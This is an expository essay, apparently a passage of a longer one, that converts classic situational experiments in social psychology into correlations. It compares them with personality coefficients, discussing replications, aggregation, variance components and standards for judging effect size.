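For the bystander result, r = .38 (ignoring the sign) gives z = .40. With 52 students, the standard error is 1/√49 = .143. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives .12 to .68, which converts back to a 95% interval of .12 to .59 for the correlation. The method assumes two normally distributed variables, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no outcomes.

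An effect of .12 would be one of the weaker findings in personality research, while .59 would be well above any ceiling the critics proposed. The payment interval is even wider, from .03 to .59. In the main calculations, the intervals for all five effects include both .30, the limit that people read into Mischel's book, and .40, the limit that Nisbett later proposed. The classic experiments are therefore too small to establish whether situational effects exceed either limit. Estimating a correlation of .40 to within about .10 in either direction would take roughly 270 people.

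Small samples also bias effect sizes upward if mainly significant results become well known. With 40 people, r must be at least .31 to be significant at the usual .05 level. Suppose the true correlation is .20 and many experimenters each test it on 40 people. Only about 23 percent will get a significant result, and their correlations will average about .39. A literature made up of those results would look much like the list that Funder and Ozer published. The payment and hurry effects each came from 40 people and were barely significant, so a larger replication would more likely find a smaller effect than a bigger one, although this does not prove that the published effects are inflated.

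### What later studies found

Later evidence bears on four of the five effects. None of the studies below varied hurry.

Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 participants from 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, of whom 43.6 percent obeyed to the end. They coded each version on 14 features and used logistic regression to separate the features' effects. Obedience was lower when the victim was closer (p = .001) and when the experimenter was absent (p = .003). This supports the direction of both coefficients, but it is not a replication because it reanalyzes Milgram's own participants.

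The pooled data suggest a smaller authority effect. Across all versions, 33 percent obeyed when the experimenter was away and 46 percent when he was present, a correlation of .10. That correlation also reflects many other differences between the versions. With those differences held constant, his absence cut the odds of obedience to about a third. For instance, a cut of that size would lower obedience from 64 to 36 percent, a phi of .28.

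Haslam and colleagues report a rank correlation of −.37 for the closeness of the victim, but the counts in their article give about −.11. The −.37 is therefore not good support for the published .42, though it is similar in size. (The sign differs because they measured closeness rather than isolation.) The correlation has to be small in the pooled sample because 620 of the 740 people were at the same distance from the victim. The .29 from the four distance conditions is a better estimate than either the −.37 or the −.11.

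Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a new experiment on both effects by the psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb. Milgram had run his versions at different times and compared them afterwards, but Doliński and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 women and men to four arrangements, with the experimenter and the victim each either in the participant's room or elsewhere. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth switch, labeled 150 volts. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 participants obeyed fully, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere, a correlation of .16. With the victim elsewhere, 70 of 80 obeyed fully, compared with 57 of 80 when the victim was in the room, a correlation of .20.

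These are the same two manipulations in a milder procedure, and both effects go in the direction Milgram found. Both are at most about half the published values, but the comparison is not quite fair, because about 80 percent of people obeyed, which limits phi to .50, and the experiment could not detect anyone who would have refused at a higher voltage.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants. The average difference was −0.35 in units close to Cohen's d, which converts to an r of about −.17. The presence of other people tends to reduce helping, but by less than half as much as the −.38 from Darley and Latané's original experiment would suggest. The two figures are statistically compatible, since −.17 is inside the interval for the original experiment. They also describe different situations, because the meta-analysis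 covers many kinds of emergency, whereas Darley and Latané varied the number of unseen listeners to one seizure.

A single coefficient for "number of bystanders" averages over different kinds of emergency, and the effect can vary greatly between them. The British Psychological Society reports an earlier experiment by Fischer's group in which a man became violent and participants could help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of participants helped if they were alone and 6 percent if someone else was with them. When he was large and brutish, the rates were 44 and 40 percent. Assuming groups of equal size, the correlations between another person's presence and helping are about −.49 for the small man and −.04 for the large one.

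The evidence on cognitive dissonance is the least favorable. After the early payment experiments, researchers mostly switched to varying how free people felt to refuse. They asked students to write an essay supporting a policy they opposed, either stressing that it was voluntary or telling them to do it. In theory, students who felt free to refuse would have less of an excuse for what they wrote, and so would change their attitudes more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, most of which used an essay arguing for higher tuition fees.

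The replication followed an experiment with 10 people per group and a d of 2.40 (r = .77). In two earlier meta-analyses, the average effects of such experiments were d = 0.81 and d = 0.51, or correlations of about .38 and .25. The .38 correlation is very close to the published payment coefficient. In the replication, students with more choice felt much freer to refuse, but their attitudes were no more favorable than those of students with less choice. The difference was d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04, or about −.05 to .02 as a correlation.

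Students who argued for the unpopular policy did end up slightly more favorable to it than students who wrote about something neutral (d = 0.26, or r = .13). Vaidis and colleagues say dissonance could be the cause, but acknowledge that the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

Vaidis and colleagues also kept everyone in their main analysis, including people who refused to write the essay or argued the wrong side. They point out that the usual exclusion of such people can create a false effect, because those with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Festinger and Carlsmith had excluded more students from the $1 condition than from the $20 condition. If those students still found the tasks dull, excluding them would have made the $1 group look more enthusiastic than it was. In the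 2024 study, however, the effect of choice remained near zero after people who had not complied were excluded.

Nobody in the 2024 study received $1 or $20 for lying, so it does not directly test the −.36 coefficient. But payment and choice are supposed to work in the same way, by giving people more or less of an excuse for saying something they don't believe. The choice manipulation failed in a sample about 100 times larger, which is a good reason to put less weight on the payment result than on the other four.

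## Choosing the personality figure to compare

The personality correlations of .30 and .40 in Funder and Ozer's comparison also depend on choices. Personality researchers report several kinds of correlation, all written as r. Some relate a questionnaire to one act, some relate one act to another, and some relate a person's average one month to their average the next. Depending on which kind we use, the effect of personality can look smaller than the bystander effect or more than twice as large.

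### One questionnaire, one act

Mischel's personality coefficient relates a single questionnaire score to behavior, often a single act on a single day. In the bystander experiment, for example, each personality correlation related one trait scale to how quickly students responded to one seizure. This kind of correlation can fairly be compared with an experimental r, which also describes the effect of one variable on one act. Neither figure measures the whole influence of the person or the situation, because each covers only one trait or one situational variable, such as the number of listeners.

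Other studies correlate behavior in one situation with behavior in another, without using a questionnaire. Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* (1992) describes a famous early example, in which Hartshorne and May (1928) gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. The correlations between different measures of dishonesty ran from about zero to .31, and Hartshorne and May concluded that dishonesty depended mainly on the situation. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that the low correlations might only show that the investigators had grouped together acts that meant different things to the children. For example, a child might lie to avoid punishment but have no reason to steal because they had plenty of pocket money.

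We also have to convert a correlation between two acts before comparing it with an experimental r. Suppose that each act reflects a stable tendency in the person and other influences peculiar to the occasion. If the tendency accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each act, and the acts have nothing else in common, they will correlate .20. This correlation is already a share of variance, so squaring it is a mistake. We should instead take its square root, .45, which is how strongly a perfect measure of the tendency would correlate with one act.

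The same conversion raises Newcomb's average correlation of .14 between boys' behavior in different situations to its square root, .37, which is about the same as the effect of the number of bystanders. Nisbett's .40, if it refers to behavior in two situations, would become .63, and traits would explain 40 percent of the variance instead of 16. No actual questionnaire would correlate this highly with behavior, because none measures the tendency perfectly. The calculation also favors the person over a single manipulation, since the tendency includes everything stable about the person that affects the behavior. The converted correlation is better compared with the eta of .48 for all 21 versions of Milgram's experiment.

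### Averaging over many acts

Aggregation means averaging or adding up a person's behavior over many occasions before correlating it. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between two totals of k acts each, if single acts correlate r with one another:

correlation between totals = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For r = .20 and ten acts, this is 2 / 2.8 = .71. The stable tendency pushes all ten acts in the same direction, so its variance in the total is 10² × .20 = 20. Influences specific to each occasion partly cancel out, so their variance is 10 × .80 = 8. The stable tendency therefore accounts for 20/28, or .71, of the variance in the total.

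This .71 is the reliability of the total, or how strongly it would correlate with another total of the same kind. A questionnaire's correlation with the total rises more slowly as acts are added. The last column below assumes that the questionnaire correlates .20 with each single act.

| Acts in each total | Correlation between two totals | Questionnaire with total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
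| 2 | .33 | .26 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 50 | .93 | .43 |

As the number of acts grows, the questionnaire's correlation approaches .45 but never exceeds it, because aggregation removes the noise in the behavior but can't make the questionnaire a better measure of the trait.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein, the best-known advocate of aggregation, argued that traits are broad tendencies, so they should predict how people behave on average, and that most earlier studies had tested them against one or two acts. According to Krahé, one of Epstein's studies had people report their emotions every day for a month. For pleasant emotions, the first day correlated .36 with the second, but the average of the odd days correlated .88 with the average of the even days. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts about .89 for averages over 14 or 15 days. The reliability of pleasant emotions ranged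 from .95 for the steadiest person to .13 for the least steady.

David Buss and Kenneth Craik found a similar pattern with questionnaires. They asked people which of 100 dominant acts they had ever performed, and how often. Two standard dominance questionnaires and a self-rating typically correlated only .10 to .20 with single acts. The questionnaires correlated .31 to .67 with a total of the 25 acts that judges considered most typical of dominance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people filled in the questionnaires and recalled the acts, so someone who likes to think of themselves as dominant could score high on both.

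Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, reduced the problem of faulty memory by having 42 students record their feelings and activities when a watch alarm went off, at two random times a day for six weeks. Across 3,512 occasions, single responses were seldom highly consistent, but the students' averages tended to be consistent between situations as different as working and relaxing, or being alone and talking to someone. Their average levels of positive and negative feeling were also stable, each correlating about .80 over three weeks. These were still self-reports, mostly of feelings, so they don't show whether helping or obedience would be as stable.

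The situationists' simplest reply is that we often need to predict a single act. The man having the seizure depended on what a particular student did in the next few minutes, not on the student's average helpfulness over a year. Funder answers in the W. W. Norton textbook that someone choosing a roommate or an employee mostly wants to know how the person will act in general. Both are right about their own examples, so the correlation to use depends on the decision. For a rare emergency, it is the lower, single-act correlation.

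Walter Mischel and Philip Peake raised a different objection, based on their study of college students' friendliness and conscientiousness. Averaging over repeated occasions made each behavior more stable over time but did little to raise the correlations between different behaviors. Krahé notes that two later reanalyses of their data found substantially more consistency. Another critic, Thomas Monson, suspected that totals are predictable mainly because a longer list of acts is more likely to include one that the trait predicts well. He and his colleagues showed that once a list contained such an act, adding more acts did not raise the correlation between the total and the trait.

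Comparing aggregated personality figures with experiments that measured one act also favors personality, because aggregation would raise the experiments' correlations too. Suppose a manipulation explains 16 percent of the variance in a single act (r = .40), stable differences between people explain 20 percent (r = .45), and chance influences on the occasion explain the other 64 percent. If each person instead performed ten acts in the same condition, averaging would reduce the chance part from 64 to 6.4. The total would then be 16 + 20 + 6.4 = 42.4, and both correlations would rise by the same factor, to √(16/42.4) = .61 for the manipulation and √(20/42.4) = .69 for the person.

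It would therefore be unfair to compare Epstein's .88 with the −.38 for bystanders. It would also be unfair to use correlations for the stability of traits over time, which even situationists did not seriously dispute. Krahé cites correlations of .70 and above for self-ratings and observers' ratings over periods of up to 30 years. These are among the highest correlations in personality research, but they measure how stable people's scores are, and a stable score may still predict a given act poorly.

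### Keeping one's rank and acting the same

Whether someone who is quiet at work and noisy at home is evidence against traits depends on what we mean by consistency. Absolute consistency means that a person acts the same way everywhere. Relative consistency means that people keep their rank order, so those who do more of something in one situation also do more of it in another. The W. W. Norton textbook gives the example of a party and a line at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Nearly everyone talks more at the party, but the most talkative person there will probably also be the most talkative in the line.

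In this invented example, five people spend half an hour in each place, and an observer records how many minutes each of them talks:

| Person | In line | At the party | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Dev | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Eve | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Average | 6 | 12 | 9 |

The party doubles the average amount of talking. If we treat the ten figures as an experiment with two groups, the situation correlates .73 with talking, far more than any of the classic manipulations did. Yet the two columns of individual figures correlate .80, so people's relative standing is also very stable. Everyone talks at least four minutes more at the party, so there is no absolute consistency. A situationist looking only at the bottom row and a trait theorist looking only at the order within each column could both claim a strong result.

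Trait theorists rarely claimed absolute consistency. Krahé quotes two of them, Douglas Kenrick and David Funder, calling it a "straw man". But Krahé also points out that relative consistency has a weakness, because it describes a group. If two people out of four behave the same way in both situations while the other two change dramatically, the rank order may be scrambled, which makes the correlation low even though half of the people were perfectly consistent. Mischel thought it was a mistake to look for personality in a stable rank order, because a person's characteristic pattern of changing between situations is itself part of their personality.

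### Traits and manipulations in the same people

One way to avoid mismatched figures is to measure a trait and vary the situation in the same experiment, so that the units, people and outcome are the same for both. Darley and Batson did this in their study of hurried seminary students, and hurry correlated much more strongly with helping than religiosity did. On the graded scale of helping, the correlation was −.42 for hurry, compared with −.16, −.08 and −.07 for religion as a quest, as a means and as an end. The gap was even larger for whether students helped at all.

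This is good evidence that hurry mattered more than these three scales did in this experiment, but much weaker evidence about personality in general. A study of 40 people could easily have missed a typical personality coefficient. The participants were also all training at the same seminary and probably differed less in religiosity than the general public does, while the levels of hurry were not restricted in this way. If the participants' spread on a trait were half the public's, a correlation of .30 would shrink to about .16.

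Among the 16 students who stopped or helped indirectly, personality did predict the kind of help they gave. Those who saw religion as a quest gave more tentative help (r = −.53). Those with more orthodox beliefs were more likely to persist after the man said he was fine, for instance by insisting on taking him for coffee (r = .63). Hurry and the topic of the talk had no significant effect on the kind of help given. Darley and Batson suggested that the situation dominates the decision to stop because people make it in an instant, and that personality has more influence on how they then help. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data, and the confidence interval for the −.53 runs from −.81 to −.05.

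A later obedience study, Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009), had different results. It repeated a version of Milgram's experiment but stopped early for ethical reasons. Some participants first watched someone posing as a participant refuse to continue. This had no detectable effect on how often they obeyed, although defiant peers had been one of the strongest manipulations in Milgram's series, where two of them refused during the session. There was some evidence that empathic concern and a desire for control affected how participants responded, while men and women obeyed equally often. Neither experiment can settle whether traits or situations matter more, because each tested only a few of the traits and circumstances that could affect the behavior.

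### Dividing up the variance

To estimate the influence of persons as a whole, researchers can put the same people through several situations and divide the variation in their behavior into variance components. A variance component is the share of all variation due to one source. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016), a review of such studies, distinguishes three sources. The person effect is how far someone's average over all situations differs from the overall average. The situation effect is how far a situation's average over all people differs from it. The interaction is what remains when a person responds to a particular situation differently from what those two averages would predict:

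interaction = person's score in the situation − person's average − situation's average + overall average.

For Ana at the party, the interaction is 10 − 6 − 12 + 9 = 1. She talked for one minute more than we would expect from how much she usually talks and how much people talk at parties. If we square each of the three effects and add them up over all ten figures in the table, we get 90 for situations, 72 for persons and 8 for interactions, which are 53, 42 and 5 percent of the total of 170. Published studies usually correct for chance, which changes the percentages somewhat. With only one observation of each person in each situation, we can't separate the interaction from random error, so if Ana talked for an extra minute because she had just had a coffee, that minute would count as interaction.

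Norman Endler and J. McV. Hunt pioneered this approach in the 1960s with questionnaires about anxiety in particular situations, such as starting a long car trip or receiving a summons from the police. The table shows their results and some later ones from the 2016 review, as percentages of the variance. In several of these studies, the "situations" were other people.

| What researchers measured | Situations | Persons | Situations' share | Interaction |
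|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 22 samples | Described events | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Anxiety in therapy groups | Other group members | 15 | 3 | 37 |
| Five broad traits, self-reported | A range of situations | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ratings of leadership | The people rated | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Score in a team video game | Teammates | 63 | 0 | 35 |

Endler and Hunt's 8 percent for persons is equivalent to a correlation of .28, and their 7 percent for situations to .26. Both are within the range of Mischel's personality coefficient, even though the first covers all the stable differences between people and the second covers all the average differences between the events. The larger share for interactions means people differed considerably in which events made them anxious.

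In 1973, Kenneth Bowers averaged the variance components from 11 studies and found that persons accounted for about 13 percent of the variance, situations for 10 percent and their interaction for 21 percent. The first two figures are equivalent to correlations of .36 and .32. In 1975, Irwin Sarason, Ronald Smith and Ed Diener surveyed published studies and found that the effects of both personality and situational variables were mostly small.

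Situations explained slightly less of the variance than persons in the first survey and slightly more in the second. In both surveys, neither persons nor situations explained most of the variance, which is hard to reconcile with the situationist claim that situations explain whatever traits do not.

### Shares of what?

The main objection to these percentages is that they depend on which people and which situations the researchers chose. Krahé credits Adrian Furnham and Jos Jaspars with arguing that an investigator can make a component large or small in advance by selecting a varied or a uniform sample. The five talkers show how easy this is:

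| Sample | Persons | Situations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people, line and party | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| All five people, line and a quieter gathering | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Ana and Ben only, line and party | 0% | 90% | 10% |

At the quieter gathering, everyone talks for four minutes less than at the party. The share for persons nearly doubles, although nobody's personality has changed. With only Ana and Ben, whose averages are equal, that share falls to zero. All three rows are correct for their own samples, but none shows how much personality matters to talking in general. Measuring that would require a representative sample of people and of the situations they encounter, and there is no agreed list of situations to draw from.

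Real studies show the same dependence. Krahé describes one in which people talked about themselves to several partners. The speaker's general openness accounted for 39 percent of the variance when the topic was not very personal, but only 14 percent when it was intimate. With intimate topics, nearly all the rest came from the particular pair or from error, which the study couldn't separate. Monson and his colleagues found that extraversion predicted behavior better when people were under little pressure to act outgoing or reserved. Strong pressure in an experiment may therefore both increase the situation's effect and reduce the trait's.

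Funder considers it a misuse of the analysis of variance to ask whether persons or situations are more powerful. Interactionists went further and tried to replace the question, arguing that behavior depends on how a particular person interprets and responds to a particular situation. Bowers offered this view in his critique of situationism as an alternative to both the trait and situationist positions. He also argued that the design of experiments biases them toward situations. Random assignment is meant to cancel out differences between people, and experimenters judge a manipulation successful when it changes behavior, so an experiment tends to look like a failure when behavior stays consistent.

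Random assignment also removes people's choice of situation. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) point out that people differ in how often they encounter a given situation, partly because they choose situations that suit them. Outside the laboratory, Eve may talk more than Ana both because she is more talkative and because she goes to more parties. An experiment that sends them both to the same party measures only the difference in talkativeness. A study of their everyday lives would mix the two, so it would be unclear whether to attribute the extra talking to Eve or to the parties.

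Influence can also run in the other direction. In one study that Krahé describes, married couples wrote separate accounts of their most important interaction each day. Partners tended to cooperate on a chore when one of them proposed doing it together, and to refuse when one tried to hand it to the other. Each person's behavior was part of the other's situation, so one could not treat the situation as fixed and calculate its share of the variance. Krahé observes that interactionists usually theorized about this mutual influence but measured the simpler, statistical kind of interaction in their research.

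Funder notes that statistical interactions between persons and situations seldom replicate well, probably because researchers have to measure them as what remains after removing people's general tendencies. In one study he cites, the stability of those general tendencies was about .80, but the stability of people's individual patterns of response to different situations was only about .30. A large interaction component in a single study may therefore consist partly of responses that the same people would not repeat.

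## Deciding whether a correlation of .40 is large

Funder and Ozer found that the best-known situational effects are about as large as the supposed limit for traits, but both could still be small. Whether .40 is small or large depends on the standard, and psychologists have used several that lead to different conclusions.

### Squaring the correlation

Critics of trait research usually squared .40 and reported that traits explain "only" 16 percent of the variance. Squaring makes sense when dividing up the variation in a behavior, because correlations for independent influences can be added together only after they are squared.

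The trouble starts when people read the squares as relative sizes. Funder and Ozer illustrate this with a coin-tossing game from a textbook by Darlington. A player tosses a nickel and a dime, and wins 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. The total is equally likely to be 0, 5, 10 or 15 cents, so its standard deviation is 5.59 cents. If we score each coin 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its standard deviation is .5, and

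r = (value of the coin × .5) / 5.59,

which is .447 for the nickel and .894 for the dime. Squaring gives 20 percent and 80 percent of the variance. On that reckoning the dime matters four times as much as the nickel, although it is worth only twice as much. The unsquared correlations have the right ratio. In the same sense, .40 is twice as large an effect as .20, not four times as large.

The correlations in this example have the same two-to-one ratio as the coins' values because both coins land heads half the time. If someone weighted the dime to land heads on only one toss in ten, the correlations would be .64 for the nickel and .77 for the dime, although a dime would still be worth two nickels. The spread of the cause affects r here, just as the spacing of the groups did in the bystander experiment. Funder and Ozer make the related point that years of education could correlate almost perfectly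 with salary even if each year added only a dollar, as long as it always did so.

They also ask why anyone would want to account for variance rather than standard deviation. That is a fair question, but using standard deviation makes the relation look even smaller. If we predict behavior from something that correlates .40 with it, the standard deviation of our errors is √(1 − .16), or 92 percent of what it would be without the predictor, a reduction of only 8 percent. So the same relation can be described as .40, 16 percent or 8 percent. The .40 is how many standard deviations average behavior shifts when the cause changes by one standard deviation. The 8 percent is how much knowing the cause reduces our error in predicting what one person will do, and by that measure the critics had some reason to call the relation weak.

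Their word "only" is harder to defend, because it implies that the target is perfect prediction. *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* (2023), an article about selecting employees, rejects that target. It recommends comparing a test with hiring at random and with a realistic upper limit on how well any test could do.

### Turning it into rates of success

In 1982, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a more concrete standard, the binomial effect size display. It converts a correlation into a number of successes, which, unlike a share of variance, can be weighed against a cost. We multiply r by 100, halve the result and add 50. For r = .40 this gives 70, meaning 70 successes per 100 people in one group and 30 per 100 in the other. The W. W. Norton textbook uses the display to argue that .40 is not small. An employer who could predict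 with 70 percent accuracy, instead of 50, which recruits would complete an expensive training program would save money.

However, the display is accurate only if the two groups are equal in size and exactly half of all the people succeed. The rates look different when the behavior is less common:

| Share of all people who act | Rates in the two groups when r = .40 | Correct if we predict from the group | Correct if we predict that nobody acts |
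|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% and 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 48% and 12% | 68% | 70% |
| 20% | 36% and 4% | 66% | 80% |
| 10% | impossible | – | 90% |

The second row is a problem for the textbook's argument. When 30 percent of people act, always predicting that a person won't act is correct 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than predicting from the groups. The groups still differ a lot (48 percent is four times 12 percent), but "70 percent correct" no longer shows that knowing a person's group improves our predictions.

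Milgram's experiments on the presence of the authority figure nearly meet the assumptions. In the two versions that give a correlation of .40, 62.5 percent and 22.5 percent of people obeyed to the end. The difference is 40 points, as the display would show, although both rates are lower than the display's 70 and 30 percent.

The formula also assumes that both variables are yes-or-no. This matters more for personality, because a trait questionnaire gives a graded score and often the behavior is graded too. In a footnote, Funder and Ozer acknowledge that 50 + 100r/3 is a better approximation in such cases. It comes from the tables that industrial psychologists use to judge hiring tests. With r = .40, about 63 percent of people who score above average on the trait will also be above average in the behavior. If only the behavior is yes-or-no, and half of people do it, the figure is about 67 percent.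 The usual 70 percent therefore makes traits look slightly stronger than they are in comparison with two-group experiments.

The display may also persuade people for the wrong reason. *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* reports that people find correlations more convincing when they see them as probabilities or frequencies. Presenting a hiring test's correlation this way can help sell the test, but it doesn't make the test's predictions more accurate.

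Rare outcomes also lower r itself, because of the ceiling on phi. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example about bulletproof vests. Among people who get shot, wearing a vest has a large effect on survival, but the effect size is tiny if we include the millions who never get shot. As an invented example, suppose a vest lowers the risk of death from a shooting from 80 to 20 percent. In two equal groups of shooting victims, one with vests and one without, the correlation between wearing a vest and surviving is .60. If one person in a thousand gets shot and nobody else dies, the correlation across everyone falls to about .01, even though the vest protects shooting victims just as well.

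Reporting the actual rates avoids these problems. Funder and Ozer quote figures from the Harding Center for Risk Literacy on acute bronchitis. Of 100 untreated patients, 51 still have a cough after two weeks, compared with 32 of 100 who take an antibiotic. But 23 of the treated patients feel ill in other ways, compared with 19 of the untreated. The effect on coughing is a correlation of .19, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would learn much more from the four counts.

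### Cohen's labels

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known labels for effect sizes. He called a correlation of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, which puts .40 halfway between medium and large. Researchers planning a study have to guess the size of the effect to work out how many people to recruit, and Cohen offered these conventional values to those who had no better basis for a guess.

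Cohen also warned readers about his effect size benchmarks. Romero quotes him in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble* as saying that the values had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition", and he invited people not to use them if they could avoid it. Funder and Ozer report that he later told friends he regretted suggesting them.

The label "medium" was meant for an effect that a reasonably sensitive observer could see with the naked eye, such as the difference in average IQ between clerical and semiskilled workers. The philosopher John Doris uses this idea to argue that traits are weak. He reasons that an effect of .30 is perceptible but far from dramatic, and that people who believe in character expect dramatic effects.

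Romero doubts that people can reliably judge the size of a correlation by unaided observation. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge correlations from scatterplots that show all the data. They see little relation below about .20, and they severely underestimate correlations between .20 and .60. Observers of everyday life would presumably do worse, because they have to rely on memory and a few acquaintances. If so, a true correlation of .40 could look weak to most people, and their impression would be poor evidence of its actual size.

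Romero also points out that the labels invite circular reasoning. A writer calls trait effects small to medium because they are .30 or less, but convention is the only reason to call .30 medium. An intervention that reliably reduced suicide with an r of .10 would be "small" on Cohen's scale, even though it would save lives. Primbs and colleagues go further and argue that no effect is small or large outside its context.

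Funder and Ozer largely agree, yet they offer new labels, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek". They call .10 small, .20 medium, .30 large and .40 very large. A correlation of .40 therefore ranks at least one category higher than it did under the earlier labels, although the behavior it describes is the same.

### Comparing it with other findings

Funder and Ozer base their more generous labels mainly on what psychologists typically find. Three surveys of the literature give similar averages:

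| Survey | Field | Typical r |
|---|---|---|
| Richard and colleagues, 2003 | Social psychology | .21 |
| Fraley and Marks, 2007 | Personality | .21 |
| Gignac and Szodorai, 2016 | Both | .19 |

The first two rows extend the 1983 result from a few famous experiments to whole literatures, and situational and personality effects are again about equal. The .19 is the median of 708 correlations from meta-analyses in Gignac and Szodorai (2016), *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*. A quarter of those correlations were above .29, and fewer than 3 percent were as large as .50. Effects in social psychology have a standard deviation of .15, according to the W. W. Norton textbook, so .40 is about one and a quarter standard deviations above the average. In *Correlational effect size benchmarks*, a survey of 147,328 correlations from two applied psychology journals, the values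 dividing the results into thirds were only a third to a half as large as Cohen's benchmarks.

By this standard .40 is clearly large, but Funder and Ozer warn that an effect of .40 or more is "likely to be a gross overestimate" that researchers will rarely find again in a large sample or a replication. In one major project, even the effects that replicated were about half as large the second time. Funder and Ozer give the example of an experiment in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling words related to old age. The published statistics convert to correlations of .48 and .38, with 30 people in each study. If the first were accurate, whether people had unscrambled those words would predict their walking speed slightly better than height predicts weight among American adults (.44). Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed.

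The warning also applies to the classic experiments, because their samples were small and later studies found weaker effects. It applies as well to a trait correlation of .40 from a small study of single acts. Halving .40 gives .20, which is about the average for both fields. Averaging over many acts, however, can produce much higher correlations without any exaggeration.

Field averages can be criticized as inflated, because journals prefer significant results, but correcting for this would make .40 look even more exceptional. A more serious objection is that an effect's rank among published correlations doesn't measure its consequences. If every psychologist studied trivial influences, the largest of them would still rank in the top quarter.

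Familiar correlations from outside psychology may give a better feel for the size of .40. Funder and Ozer list the effects of antihistamines on a runny nose and sneezing (.11), of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain (.14), and of sex on weight (.26), along with the correlation between elevation and average temperature (−.34). The list is meant to make .40 hard to dismiss as negligible, and it does. But these correlations come from different kinds of measurement. An average temperature summarizes many days, while each student in Darley and Latané's experiment responded to one apparent seizure. The drug correlations also depend on who took part and how the investigators scored relief.

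A laboratory effect may also change size outside the laboratory. Baumeister (2020), in *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?*, argues that experiments are good for showing that a cause has an effect but mostly useless for predicting how strong it will be in ordinary life. One reason is that experimenters screen out other influences that would normally compete with the cause. A trait correlation from daily life is measured with those influences present, so even if it equals a laboratory coefficient, the trait and the situation do not have quite the same influence.

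A correlation's importance also depends on more than its size. In a review by Roberts and colleagues that Funder and Ozer cite, personality traits, intelligence and social class all predicted mortality with correlations of .24 or less, mostly below .10. Most people would consider an effect of that size on lifespan important. Funder and Ozer add that weak influences can build up over hundreds of occasions, as the effect of a baseball player's skill does over a season. Primbs and colleagues reply that this accumulation has to be shown in each case, because people also get used to repeated influences.

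### Comparing it with what people expect

Situationists reply to all of these standards that the relevant comparison is with common sense. Ross and Nisbett (1991), in *The Person and the Situation*, accept that a correlation of .30 is far from meaningless and can be valuable for many predictions, but they argue that it falls well short of what ordinary people count on when they judge one another. They imagine a man who is hurrying across a campus and passes someone slumped in a doorway. To predict whether he will help, most people would want to know whether he is kind or callous. Ross and Nisbett say that this information would be of little use, and that whether he is late, which few people would ask about, could matter a great deal.

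The argument is about the gap between what people expect and what is true, so it still holds when effects are converted to r. If people expect traits to correlate .80 with behavior and being in a hurry to correlate .05, then finding .40 for both would contradict both common-sense expectations.

In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) concludes that behavior is "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance" and that people typically lack the kind of character that would keep them steady. In a later book, which Romero quotes, Doris says that dispositions influence behavior less than many people expect, and that situations influence it more.

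Doris and the philosopher Gilbert Harman are impressed partly by how slight the causes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes an experiment in which 88 percent of people who had found a dime in a phone booth stopped to help pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who hadn't. If the groups were equal in size, that is a correlation of about .84. An r doesn't measure how slight the cause was, so it misses this part of the argument. But a correlation of .84 from a dime is also just the kind of result Funder and Ozer warn about, and the encyclopedia notes that there were problems replicating it.

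The choice of experiments also affects how surprising the influence of situations seems. Ross and Nisbett say that a researcher creates a classic experiment by taking a familiar situation and varying a feature that might matter, ideally one whose influence most people, even the researcher's colleagues, would fail to foresee. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, credit Ross with the observation that Milgram's experiments and others like them are interesting because audiences underestimate the situation. If experimenters select for surprise, a list of classics will contain situations that people underestimate, and we can't conclude from it that people underestimate situations in general.

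Ross and Nisbett also give examples of people overestimating the power of situations. Winning a lottery changes people's lives less than most of us would guess. In the 1940s, investigators near Boston tried to prevent delinquency by giving boys from poor neighborhoods about five years of home visits, tutoring, medical care and summer camps, with disappointing results. Funder similarly argues that if we always underestimated situations, we would be constantly amazed at how easily a small change at home or in the classroom improved other people's behavior, but more often we are surprised at how little a large effort achieves.

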